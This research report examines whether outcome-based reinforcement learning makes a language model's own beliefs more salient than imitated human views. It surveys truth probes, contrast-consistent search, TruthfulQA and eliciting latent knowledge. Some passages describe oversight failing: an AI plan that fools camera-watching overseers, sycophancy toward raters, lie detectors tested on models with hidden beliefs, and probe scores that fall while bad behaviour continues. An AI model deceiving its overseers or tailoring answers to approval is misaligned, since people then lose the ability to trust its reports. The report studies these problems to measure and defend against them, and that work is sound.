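# Does outcome-based reinforcement learning make a model's own beliefs more salient than imitated human views?

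## What a language model might represent about a claim

A large language model is a neural network that learns from human writing to predict what text comes next. When someone asks it a factual question, its internal state may represent more than one answer. For example, the claim that cracking your knuckles a lot gives you arthritis is false, but many people repeat it. A person paid to compare chatbot replies might prefer a third answer, such as a friendly, cautious reply that the habit is probably a little hard on the joints and worth giving up.

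Each of these answers has a possible counterpart inside the model. The *own estimate* is whatever the model's internal state treats as most likely true, whether or not any person believes it or the model ever says it. The *human view* is what the model predicts that people, or the writers of its training text, would say is true. An *approval feature* is an internal feature that predicts what a human rater will like, or what a program trained to imitate raters will score highly. On most questions, such as the capital of France, all three give the same answer, which makes them hard to tell apart. The own estimate can also be wrong. If a model's training text about joints contained only the folklore, its own estimate would be arthritis too.

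The open question is whether later training changes which of them is most salient. Salience is how prominent a feature is in the model's internal state, which includes how easily a researcher can read it, whether a search without labels finds it first, and how much it affects the model's output.

### Training and its rewards

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the usual stages of training a language model. In pretraining, the model receives the opening of a passage, such as a Wikipedia article, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. This procedure rewards the model for matching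 what somebody wrote, whether or not it is true.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training gradually makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers usually also train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and then use its predictions in place of human ratings.

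Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards the model according to how its answer or action turned out. For example, the reward can depend on whether its solution to an equation is correct, whether an event it forecast happens, or whether its code runs. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the outcome. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function.

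Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the two objectives in the same symbols:

$$\text{RLHF:}\quad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\; r(x,y)\,\big]$$

$$\text{RLVR:}\quad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,z)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\; \mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}\,\big]$$

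Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, a probability distribution over responses with parameters $\theta$. In RLHF, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. In RLVR, $z$ is the reasoning that the model usually writes before it answers, $y^*$ is the correct answer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}$ is 1 if $y$ matches $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. For code, a set of tests can replace the match. Apart from the reasoning, the two methods differ only in the *grader*, meaning who or what assigns the reward.

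The reward changes the model in the same way in both cases. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes each update as following the gradient of the log-probability of a sampled response, multiplied by its reward, so rewarded responses become more probable. The reward therefore affects the model's internal features only through its responses. Developers commonly subtract a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0})$, which keeps the trained model near the starting model $\pi_{\theta_0}$ by growing as their output distributions diverge.

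Training stages also build on each other. *Tulu 3* applied RLVR after preference tuning, so comparing its final model with a purely pretrained one would mix the effects of both graders.

### Activations, features and probes

A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through many layers. At each layer, the vector takes in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, then goes through a small neural network. The numbers at any point are the model's *activations*. The model predicts the next word using only the last token's vector at the last layer, so any information it uses for the prediction has to reach that vector in some form.

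A *feature* is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as whether a noun is plural or perhaps whether a statement is true. Many features seem to correspond roughly to a direction in activation space, so that a statement's position along the direction gives the feature's value.

A *probe* is a small classifier, separate from the model, that reads a property off the activations. The common kind computes

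$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is an activation vector, $w$ is a direction and $b$ an offset, both fitted on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe never receives the words. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about. To fit their truth probes, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 800 true and 800 false statements.

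Probes can recover information that the model's answers leave out. A short survey of earlier probing work in *Not One Belief* (2026) includes the finding that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared probes with confidence measures taken from the model's outputs, across 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The two methods performed equally well on ordinary question answering, but probes did far better on questions built around misconceptions. We would expect this if the model's words follow the human view and something else in its activations does not. But probes trained on a single dataset performed close to chance on other datasets, and generalized better only when trained on several together, so some of what a probe detects is specific to its training examples.

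A good truth probe may detect either truth or the model's opinion of what is true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on standard true and false statements, then applied them to answers that the models had written themselves. The probes' outputs could differ from what was correct, yet they predicted when a model would retract an answer. This suggests that the probes had detected something closer to the model's own estimate of what is true than to truth itself, and that estimate is more relevant to the question of this report.

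### Where the answers come apart

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was the first systematic test of the human view. It separates two reasons why a language model might say something false. One is that the model has not learned its training data well enough. For example, GPT-3, the large OpenAI model of the time, gave 1241 × 123 as 14812, when the product is 152,643. The other is that the model has learned the data well, and the false answer has a high likelihood under the distribution of text it trained on. The paper calls such an answer an *imitative falsehood*. The knuckle question comes from this benchmark, and GPT-3 answered it with the arthritis story.

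The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. The largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. For a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model generated "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest generated an answer predicting seven years of bad luck.

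Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so some failures might have come from odd phrasing rather than imitation. However, larger models did better than smaller ones on control questions with the same syntax but no misconception, which is evidence against the phrasing explanation.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that the trend with size no longer holds, even for models that have had only pretraining. They also find that pretrained models score well below chat models of similar general ability, and take this as a sign that later training makes models substantially more truthful. Later training might have brought out an estimate of the model's own that was already there, or taught the model a set of approved corrections to famous myths. We can't tell which from the scores.

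The test questions are also flawed because the writing style of the answers hints at which one is true. *Judging by the cover* describes a plain logistic regression that uses six features of style to pick the true answer in the two-choice version 68.9% of the time, without seeing the question. Negation provides most of the signal, so a probe fitted on these answers could appear to detect truth when it is actually detecting negation.

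TruthfulQA measures models' outputs, so it cannot show that GPT-3 internally represented a better answer than the one it gave. Lin and colleagues remark in a footnote that it would be hard to decide whether a model really "knows" an answer.

Raters' choices give one reason to think a model might represent approval separately from truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) finds that both people and preference models (another name for reward models) sometimes chose a well-written reply that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over one that corrected it. A model that learned to predict such choices would need to track something besides truth, though it is less clear how much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which covers three large preference datasets, finds that preferred replies are only somewhat more validating on average, that ties are common,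 and that the largest margins often fall where agreement is appropriate. Approval and truth therefore overlap a great deal, and a test has to look for cases where they differ. Raters' preferences alone also cannot show that a model holds approval as a distinct feature.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difference between a model's own estimate and a human view. An AI runs a vault that holds a diamond. Its core is a predictor, which takes in the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve the plans whose predicted video ends with the diamond in place.

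Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine. To predict that video, the predictor must have represented, somewhere in its computation, that the camera would stop showing the room. Christiano and colleagues call this information, which the predictor has but people can't see, *latent knowledge*.

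The obvious remedy is to train a second output, a *reporter*, that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for simple cases and hope the reporter also answers correctly in hard ones, but two quite different reporters would fit that training data.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's location and outputs "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The *human simulator* instead works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and outputs that conclusion without using the predictor's representation.

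The translator and the simulator give identical answers, and so have identical loss, wherever the people who labelled the data were right. Training on correct labels therefore doesn't favour the translator. If the labellers made any mistakes, training favours the simulator, which reproduces them. When the vault AI finds a plan that fools people, the two give different answers, and the simulator's answer is that all is well.

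Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into theorems. They define an honest answer as the value that is most probable on the agent's own model of the world, which is very nearly the agent's own estimate put into words, and distinguish it from a truthful answer. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest but untruthful when passing on one of their errors. Their *evaluation simulator* generalises the human simulator to any grader, human or not.

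They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent capable enough to do well under all changes of circumstance is the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes outside it, a training method that doesn't favour any of the equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. This result shows that the simulator can arise, but not how likely that is. It covers only methods that choose among agents by their behaviour, so it leaves open what examining the activations could add.

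Unlike the vault's reporter, which would have to build its simulation of a human, a language model plausibly already represents human views, because it was pretrained to predict what people write. These representations may be better organized than anything that could be called the model's own estimate.

### Why prominence matters

People most want access to a model's own estimate on questions they cannot answer themselves, but for those questions they have no labels with which to fit a probe. This is why there is interest in label-free methods, such as contrast-consistent search, which look for a feature that behaves like truth in that if it scores a statement as true, it scores the negation as false. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "believed by most Westerners" is about as consistent under negation as truth is. A label-free method may therefore return whichever truth-like feature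 is most prominent, and users could not tell from its output which one it had found.

Sturgeon and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can say something on someone's behalf without internally marking it as true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play historical figures, and collected false claims that each figure would have accepted, such as a claim about the luminiferous aether for Darwin. The model took on the characters almost completely, but the training raised the false claims' scores by only 0.05 on a probe scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

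However, their final position on that scale was 0.43, so they must have started at about 0.38 before the model had learned any role, which is well above the average falsehood. Perhaps they are less blatant falsehoods, or perhaps a probe for truth also partly picks up what people have believed.

The same experiments show that training can change the internal reading as well as what the model says. Emergent misalignment is a broad turn towards harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In models with emergent misalignment, the internal reading for false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

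One hypothesis is that training a model on how its answers turn out makes its own estimate more salient relative to the human view. Another is that training it on human approval does the opposite, strengthening the features that predict what raters like and making its own estimate less salient.

### What "belief" means here

Both hypotheses assume that a model has something worth calling its own estimate. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt this. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's version of a common objection, that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. They reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so improves their fitness. I think the reply answers the objection, but it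 only shows that models could have beliefs.

<br>

As a working definition, a model believes a claim to the degree that some internal representation marks the claim as true and the model uses that mark in producing its outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for such a representation, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, marking paraphrases of a claim the same way as the original and negations the opposite way. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works for claims about cities and claims about numbers, and the model should use it in producing its outputs.

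Accuracy alone is a weak guide. Herrmann and Levinstein took earlier probes that scored above 80% on common facts and added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Even a representation that meets the full set of standards could carry a human view rather than the model's own estimate. A well-organised human view could be accurate on settled facts, coherent and uniform, and a model that predicts human text would use it constantly. Telling the two apart requires *disagreement questions*, on which the model's own estimate, the human view and the approved answer differ.

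With that reservation, recent evidence supports describing language models as having beliefs. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the four standards using linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate, and uniformity appeared when the probes were trained on diverse data.

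Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, left the activations alone and worked from behaviour. They put 16 differently framed questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Then they asked whether a single number per case, a degree of belief $z$, could predict answers they had held back. For yes-or-no decisions their model was

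$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),$$

with one pair of constants for each question $j$. For highly capable models the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, and for weaker models much less often. Such models behave as if they had one opinion per case. The number $z$ would fit just as well if that opinion were a faithful forecast of what a human expert would say.

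Philosophers still disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but the working definition does not depend on the answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the modest position that a model can have mental states that need not be equivalent to human ones, much as people ascribe beliefs to animals. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as operational shorthand and acknowledge that their probes may track a related property instead, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

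The more pressing difficulty is measuring what a model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 reasoning models with hidden beliefs, checked those beliefs against the models' written reasoning, and tested four lie detectors on the models. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

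## How to measure which view is more salient

Cooney's detectors failed to determine what a model believes. Measuring whether training has made one feature more salient than another is less demanding, because a comparison can still be correct when an error affects both measurements equally.

### The order of the test

The tester starts by collecting disagreement questions, which are easiest to write as claims with three yes-or-no labels: whether the claim is true, whether most people would say it is true, and whether raters would prefer a reply that asserts it. A good test set has about the same number of claims for each of the eight combinations of labels. If people were right about every claim, or wrong about every claim, a single direction in the activations would represent both the truth and the human view, and the test could not distinguish them.

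Some suitable test material already exists. Cho and colleagues use misconceptions, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, use political statements labelled for both accuracy and political stance, with the two labels uncorrelated. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses short scenes in which a character is wrong about an object's colour, and randomises whether the text mentions the real or the believed colour first.

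Famous misconceptions are convenient but weak tests. Many texts both repeat and debunk them, so a model that names Canberra, not Sydney, as Australia's capital may only be predicting what a better-informed writer would say. A calculation with a tempting wrong answer is a stronger test if nobody has written down the right one. The truth label can stand in for the model's own estimate only where the model can work out the answer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. A cautious tester therefore leaves out claims if the model has no apparent way to work out whether they are true.

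After collecting the claims, the tester measures the salience of each feature in the starting model, trains the model, and measures again with the same prompts, layer and token position. Training changes activations regardless of what it rewards, so the tester also has to train a second copy of the starting model for the same amount under a control reward.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) includes a useful control. In the main task, a model judged whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. One scheme rewarded the answer "underivable" only when a program accepted the model's evidence for it. The control, called a lottery, rewarded the same answer at random, at the rate at which the starting model's evidence had passed the program's check. Both schemes therefore had the same expected reward at the start. But in one set of runs, the lottery rewarded 77.2% of valid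 attempts and 77.3% of invalid ones, so it gave the model no information about which attempts were valid. Some runs that differed only in their random seed ended quite differently, so one run of each kind is not enough.

Let $O$ be the salience of the own estimate after training and $H$ the salience of the human view, on whatever measure the tester has chosen. The result of the test is

$$(O-H)_{\text{outcome}} - (O-H)_{\text{control}}.$$

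The starting values cancel because both copies begin as the same model, but they are still needed to tell whether the model's own estimate rose or the human view fell. Replacing the lottery with human approval as the other reward compares the two hypotheses directly.

### Four measures

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of salience. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of what strong models learn from weaker ones, lists finding a good one among the open questions. Four measures are in use, and they can give conflicting results.

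The most common measure of salience is how well a probe reads the feature. The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher on the probe than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true claims score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The true claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 means every true claim scores above every false one, and 0 means the reverse. AUROC does not depend on the cutoff between "true" and "false". On the claims that people get wrong, a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for popular opinion add up to 1, so one number is enough to tell which of them the probe follows.

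A high AUROC shows that a probe trained on labelled examples can find the information, but the model may not use it, and the probe can pick out even a very faint direction. AUROC also can't show which view is more salient if probes for truth and popular opinion both score 0.99. In that case, the number of labelled examples each probe needs may be more informative. Cho and colleagues found that 25 examples were enough to reach 90% of the full-data score on GPT-2.

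Another measure is the share of the activations' variance that the feature takes up,

$$v(w)=\frac{w^\top\Sigma\, w}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma},$$

where $w$ is a vector of length 1 along the feature's direction, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations over the test claims, and its trace, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, is their total variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) lists directions in descending order of this share.

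Variance is a flawed measure of salience because it depends on the test set as well as the model. If switching a feature between its two values moves the activations by a distance $d$, and a fraction $q$ of the claims have one of the values, the feature contributes a variance of $q(1-q)d^2$. That is $0.25d^2$ for an even split and $0.09d^2$ for a nine-to-one split. A test set in which half the claims were popular but nine-tenths were true would therefore make the human view look nearly three times as prominent, even if the model represented both equally strongly. High variance also doesn't show that the model uses a feature, since even sentence length can account for much of the variance.

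An experimenter can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and watching the output. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, and erasure removes the direction. Cho and colleagues used steering to shift the rate of hallucinations, meaning confident false answers, by 9.1 points on six models. On disagreement questions, the natural measure is how much steering it takes to change the output from the popular answer to the true one, compared with how much it takes to change it back.

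Steering can fail for reasons that have little to do with salience. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) distinguishes between the direction that best separates true and false claims and the direction in which a claim's activations would have to move for the model to treat it as false. The two are guaranteed to coincide only if truth is uncorrelated with every other feature. Otherwise, steering along the probe's direction may have little effect, even in a model that relies on truth. Very strong steering can instead change the output simply because it moves the activations to values they never normally take.

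The last measure is which feature a method that uses no labels finds first. This measure needs a longer explanation because the best-known such method had a different purpose.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to read answers from a model's activations without using labels or the model's outputs. The method starts by writing each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" is $x^+$ and "Are cats mammals? No" is $x^-$. These texts differ in their last word and in which of them is true. To remove the effect of the last word, the method takes all the "Yes" texts, subtracts their average activation vector from each, and then does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe turns what is left into a probability $p(x)$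 that the text is true. The method adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over the questions:

$$L = \big(p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big)^2+\min\big(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always returned 0.5 would also minimise this term, so the second term penalises that probe by $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and rewards confident answers. The predicted answer to a question is "yes" if the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ is above 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation scored better on the test set.

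Now take a disagreement question to which the right answer is yes and the popular answer is no. A probe might follow either the model's own estimate or the human view:

| The probe follows | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the own estimate | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| the human view | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

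A probe that follows the model's own estimate has the same loss as one that follows the human view, so consistency can't be used to choose between them. A probe that followed the model's own estimate on half of the questions and the human view on the rest would also have the same loss.

CCS worked better than its permissive loss would suggest. Burns and colleagues tested it on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the datasets, they found that CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one label. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, so it had learned more than a feature specific to the reviews.

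They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have known the right answer to some questions it got wrong. But a footnote reports that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the model's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual, not because it was imitating mistakes.

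Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature, partly because CCS could sometimes do well with a single pair of texts. They also found that the top component from PCA on the differences between the two halves of each pair reached 70.1% accuracy. But the datasets consisted of questions that informed people answer correctly, such as whether a film review was positive, so a probe for the human view would have scored about as well.

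### Whatever is most prominent

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can have zero loss while always predicting an arbitrary yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. One such probe has $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express these predictions or that fitting would find such a probe.

To see what fitting finds, they ran CCS, PCA and a clustering method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using film reviews. When they added "Banana" to the end of half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance. PCA and clustering sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes also did this, with 100% accuracy, but others that differed only in their random starting point did not.

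The probe in the theorem scores high for "Banana" with a positive label or "Shed" with a negative one. It therefore gives the two halves of a pair opposite scores, as consistency requires, even though both contain the same extra word. Subtracting the average of each group removes the label itself but not this combination of word and label.

Another experiment tests something closer to a human view. The prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and said at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. All the methods then predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes might only have detected whether the label matched the word Alice used.

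A subtler version avoided this problem. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave a wrong answer about companies, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the text in question. Nearly half of the CCS probes still predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given for companies, while staying fairly accurate on everything else. PCA and clustering mostly predicted the correct topic. To detect Alice's influence on the probes, the experimenters had to decide which end of each probe meant "true" using only the texts that were not about companies. A tester with disagreement questions should likewise decide this using the claims on which everyone agrees.

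One reply to the critique is that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so a researcher could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own beliefs. Burns had already made this argument in 2022. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model can use the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people to predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs would satisfy the same consistency conditions. They expect more sophisticated conditions to fail for the same reason.

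*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS as removing the most salient difference between the halves of a pair, their wording, in the hope that the next most salient difference is knowledge. It tries to repair the method by grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this and did not think it changed their conclusions.

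Schouten and Bloem tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately. On true and false statements about cities, full CCS was 99% accurate, the confidence term alone 98%, and the consistency term alone 70%. They found that the confidence term draws the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most. These directions often carry the contrast between the two halves of a pair, because the pairs were built to differ in that way. CCS's accuracy therefore depended more on how prominent truth was in the activations than on its logical structure.

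I think the critique succeeds against CCS as a way to find what a model knows, but a method that returns the most prominent feature is useful for measuring salience. The tester can fit CCS from many random starting points, before and after training, and count how many probes track the truth and how many track popular opinion. This count is rough, since Schouten and Bloem found that accuracy on some datasets had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 points across 30 starting points. It also overlaps with the variance measure, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. Schouten and Bloem's replacement for CCS looks for directions along which the halves of a pair differ a lot relative to what they share. It has an exact solution, so it doesn't depend on random starting points.

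Salience can also be measured by how strong the distraction has to be. In an instruction-tuned version of T5, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the result was as clear. If outcome-based training increased the number of repetitions needed and the lottery did not, that would be good evidence for the first hypothesis.

### Salience in weak-to-strong generalization

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studied how a strong model behaves after training on labels from a weaker, more error-prone model. The strong model often ended up more accurate than its supervisor. One proposed explanation was that the right concept was already salient in the strong model, so even poor labels were enough to identify it.

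The study measured salience by the accuracy of a linear probe on the model's final activations, averaged over a set of language tasks. A probe fitted with correct labels reached 72%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%, so the model had the concepts, but a linear probe could not fully recover them. After the model was fine-tuned on the weak model's flawed labels, a new probe fitted with correct labels reached 78%, which closed 60% of the gap. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), a later study, also reports that fine-tuning on weak labels makes the true concept more linearly separable.

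The study also tested a way to raise salience without labels. The strong model first received more ordinary next-word training on conversations from a dataset of human preferences, with the preferences left out, and was then trained on weak labels as before. The strong model's accuracy normally falls between the weak supervisor's and what it could reach with correct labels. The extra training increased the share of that gap the model recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

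These numbers are from 2023 and the models are old, but they still matter for interpreting test results. Training a model to imitate a flawed supervisor made the truth easier to detect. So if a truth probe improves after outcome-based training, the outcomes may not be the reason, because any practice on the task might have had the same effect. Only a comparison with the control reward can distinguish these explanations.

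The study also describes a way its setup makes the result look too favorable, which it calls "imitation saliency". Its strong models had never learned to predict what weak models say, whereas pretraining does teach a model to predict what people say. Errors in human labels may therefore be much easier for a model to learn to imitate than a small model's errors were.

### Label-free methods since 2025

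Newer label-free methods look for a whole set of labels that hang together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call theirs internal coherence maximization. It searches for the labels $y_i$ that give the highest value of

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled examples. The sum measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts from a few random labels, often eight, and changes labels one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it.

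On TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, fine-tuning on the labels it found worked as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. The TruthfulQA result suggests that the most coherent way for Llama 3 70B to sort those claims was by truth rather than popularity. However, a model can identify many of the correct answers in that benchmark from style alone, and sorting by style would also be coherent.

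Tasks that people do badly give stronger evidence. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human annotators picked out the man's post 60% of the time. The label-free method was right 80% of the time, the same as training on correct labels, so it can't have been reproducing what annotators would guess. But people rarely write down guesses about who wrote a blog post, so there may have been no well-formed human view for the model's own view to compete with. The posts that annotators got wrong would make good disagreement questions.

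Wen and colleagues also built a task that the method was bound to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance. No coherence score could have identified this preference, because the model had no reason to connect mentioning the sun with good poetry.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory of such methods. It treats the most coherent set of answers as the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model, and argues that a pretrained model is the best available prior for this purpose. That may well be right for accuracy in general, but the prior comes from human text. Where a popular error has a shorter description than the truth, choosing the shortest description seems to favour the error.

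Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when something is more prominent than truth. They applied label-free methods, and methods that learn from easy labelled examples, to pretrained models with no later training. In one experiment, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, after the researchers had added an irrelevant feature to one solution chosen at random. When the feature was a character who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

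The result was starker for political statements. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA directions, and these did not reliably fix the other problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, then, agreement and political leaning were more salient than truth before any training on rewards. The test needs this kind of baseline, and a tester can compare the drop in accuracy before and after training.

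### How a measurement can mislead

The most likely mistake is to rely on questions that people answer correctly. A probe fitted on them may track the model's own estimate, the human view or a mixture of the two, so the test has to use claims on which the labels for the two differ. Sturgeon and colleagues found some evidence that a model can represent truth and popular opinion separately. They fitted one probe to separate falsehoods that people of a historical era believed from falsehoods that nobody believed, and its direction was nearly at right angles to that of their truth probe.

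However, the two features may not be separate directions. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* finds that the models it studied use the same slot for the believed colour and the real colour, and route one or the other to it. If popular opinion works like that, a probe on the slot will read whichever answer the prompt calls for, so the result will depend on how the tester phrased the question.

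Probes also respond to topic and wording, which helps explain why Cho and colleagues found poor transfer between datasets. Label-free methods can have the same problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS needs someone to build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. Negating the claims is a good check, because it should reverse the reading of a probe that tracks truth but barely change that of a probe that responds to vocabulary. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned models on different "worlds", each with its own claims, and read both the claims and their negations along a truth direction. A tester can also hold out whole topics, and fit a simple classifier to the words alone to see how much of the result depends on the model.

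The choice of prompt also affects the measurement. Farquhar and colleagues found that an instruction to interpret each TruthfulQA question literally raised the accuracy of label-free methods on Chinchilla. If training makes a model take questions more literally, the same prompt could produce a different result after training, so the measurement is worth repeating with several prompts.

The last problem is which probe to use on the trained model. A frozen probe, fitted before training and applied unchanged afterwards, shows whether the claims still lie where they used to along the old direction. A refit probe, fitted anew on the trained model, shows whether the distinction is still readable anywhere. Their results can differ widely. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, a refit probe was 97.5% accurate and the frozen probe only 50.8%, but the frozen probe's AUROC was still 0.92 because the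 scores had shifted past the old cutoff while mostly keeping their order.

A low reading from a frozen probe could therefore mean that the feature has weakened, that its direction has rotated, or that all the scores have shifted together. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score for a bad behaviour can fall while the behaviour continues. Even a change in formatting can shift the scores. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probe on plain text and applied it to chats, which moved the scores but not the direction, so they compared gaps between groups of claims instead of absolute scores.

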